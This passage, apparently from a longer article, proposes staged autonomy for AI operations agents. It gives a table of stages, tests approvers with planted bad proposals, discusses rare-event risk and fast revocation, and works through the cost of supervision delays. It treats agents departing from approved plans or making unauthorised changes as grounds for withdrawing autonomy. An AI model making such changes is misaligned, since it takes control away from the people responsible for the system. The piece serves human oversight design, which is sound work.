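Google moves its agents up the scale one level at a time. An agent can act without approval only after it has sustained a statistically significant success rate on incidents for which human experts have verified the right response. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the verified one, including the program and its version, so a general suggestion to roll back would fail.

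The table sketches a similar process for a company that wants to hand over more of a system like the payout job.

| Stage | Entry condition | Evidence needed | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A separate account that can't change anything | Attempted changes fail | The agent reaches data it shouldn't see |
| Proposing | A set of past cases with verified answers | Good results on cases the agent hasn't seen | Confident wrong answers become more common |
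| Changing with approval | Dry runs, a tested rollback and an approver with enough time | Approvers reject bad proposals planted among the real ones | Approvers miss the planted ones, or the agent departs from an approved plan |
| Changing with later review | A list of permitted changes, all reversible and easy to detect | 300 approved changes of that type in a row without harm | One harmful or unauthorised change, or a failed test of the backups |
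| Setting priorities within limits | A written purpose, fixed limits and a person who answers for the system | Months in which the owner would have chosen the same priorities | The owner can no longer explain what the agent is doing and why |

Agents already work at several of these stages. The Kiro team's agent, which has read-only cloud accounts, is at the second. Claude is at the third stage in its work at Bun. Since the port, a program there has tested the toolkit with random input around the clock and sent each fault it finds to Claude, which writes a fix for people to review. This process has produced about 15 pull requests.

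The planted proposals matter because a record of approvals is weak evidence if the approvers don't read the plans. An approver who accepts a planted plan to delete the live database probably didn't read the previous 200 plans either.

A run of 300 harmless changes suggests a rate of harm below 1%, by the same calculation as for destructive actions. That may be low enough for a change that costs $500 to repair, but it is not nearly low enough for one that could cost $20 million. The result applies only to one type of change and one version of the agent. If the company switches to a new model, the agent should need approval again until it has passed the stored cases.

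A company should be able to withdraw an agent's autonomy faster than it grants it, without waiting for an investigation. Google's program for checking proposed changes can require approval even when an agent normally acts alone, and engineers can simultaneously revoke all agents' permission to act without approval. The company then needs people who can take over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, but their L3 still relies on people to handle novel incidents, which are the hardest. A company that follows their advice should at least rehearse such incidents.

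At the last stage, the agent might decide which outdated libraries to update first or which recurring alert to investigate, within a budget and without access to the reliability target. It would do much of an owner's daily work, but a person would still answer for the system and could change its purpose.

### Rare events

A good record on routine work is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare events, and the staged process can't fully solve this problem. The team with a possible $20 million disaster could pass every test in the table and still have the disaster in its eleventh year. More routine successes don't help much if the rare event differs from routine work, such as a bank failing halfway through a payout. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often it succeeded or how many of the incidents were new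 to it.

Human engineers have the same problem. Few have faced the worst failure their system could suffer, and companies put them on call anyway. But an engineer can at least explain in advance what she would do and why, and two engineers often have different blind spots. If a company runs the same model on all its systems, every agent may make the same mistake at the same time.

The company can stage some rare events. For example, it can disconnect the simulated bank halfway through a payout on a copy of the system and see whether the agent stops and calls someone. It can't rehearse a failure nobody has imagined, so it also needs limits that hold whatever the agent does. Google wants its infrastructure tools to be unable to bring down production on their own, whoever uses them. A cap on the total the payout job can send in one night would limit the loss from unforeseen mistakes, including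 human ones.

### The cost of waiting

Keeping an agent under supervision can also make a system less reliable. Outages last longer when the agent has to wait for approval to restore service. Security patches stay unmerged, and bugs remain because nobody has time to fix them. Sumner says that without agents, the realistic alternative was to keep fixing Bun's memory faults one at a time.

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute. An engineer repairs it in 20 minutes, which costs $20,000. An agent acting alone makes the right repair within 2 minutes in 90% of cases, which costs $2,000, and makes things worse in the other 10%. The agent costs less on average if a wrong repair costs less than $182,000 in total. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, close to the best result in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, that limit falls to $47,000. Restarting one server by mistake will usually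 cost less than either limit, but mistakenly resuming payments to hundreds of sellers may cost more.

The published evidence for this benefit is weaker than the argument suggests. Of the two Google tools that shortened incidents, one only gave engineers a likely cause to check. The other builds dashboards and lets engineers start repairs from written playbooks, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues attribute the time saved to replacing manual data gathering. They give no comparable figure for incidents in which AI Operator acted alone. A company could let an agent act without approval on a random selection of minor incidents, require approval on the rest, and measure the difference within a few months.
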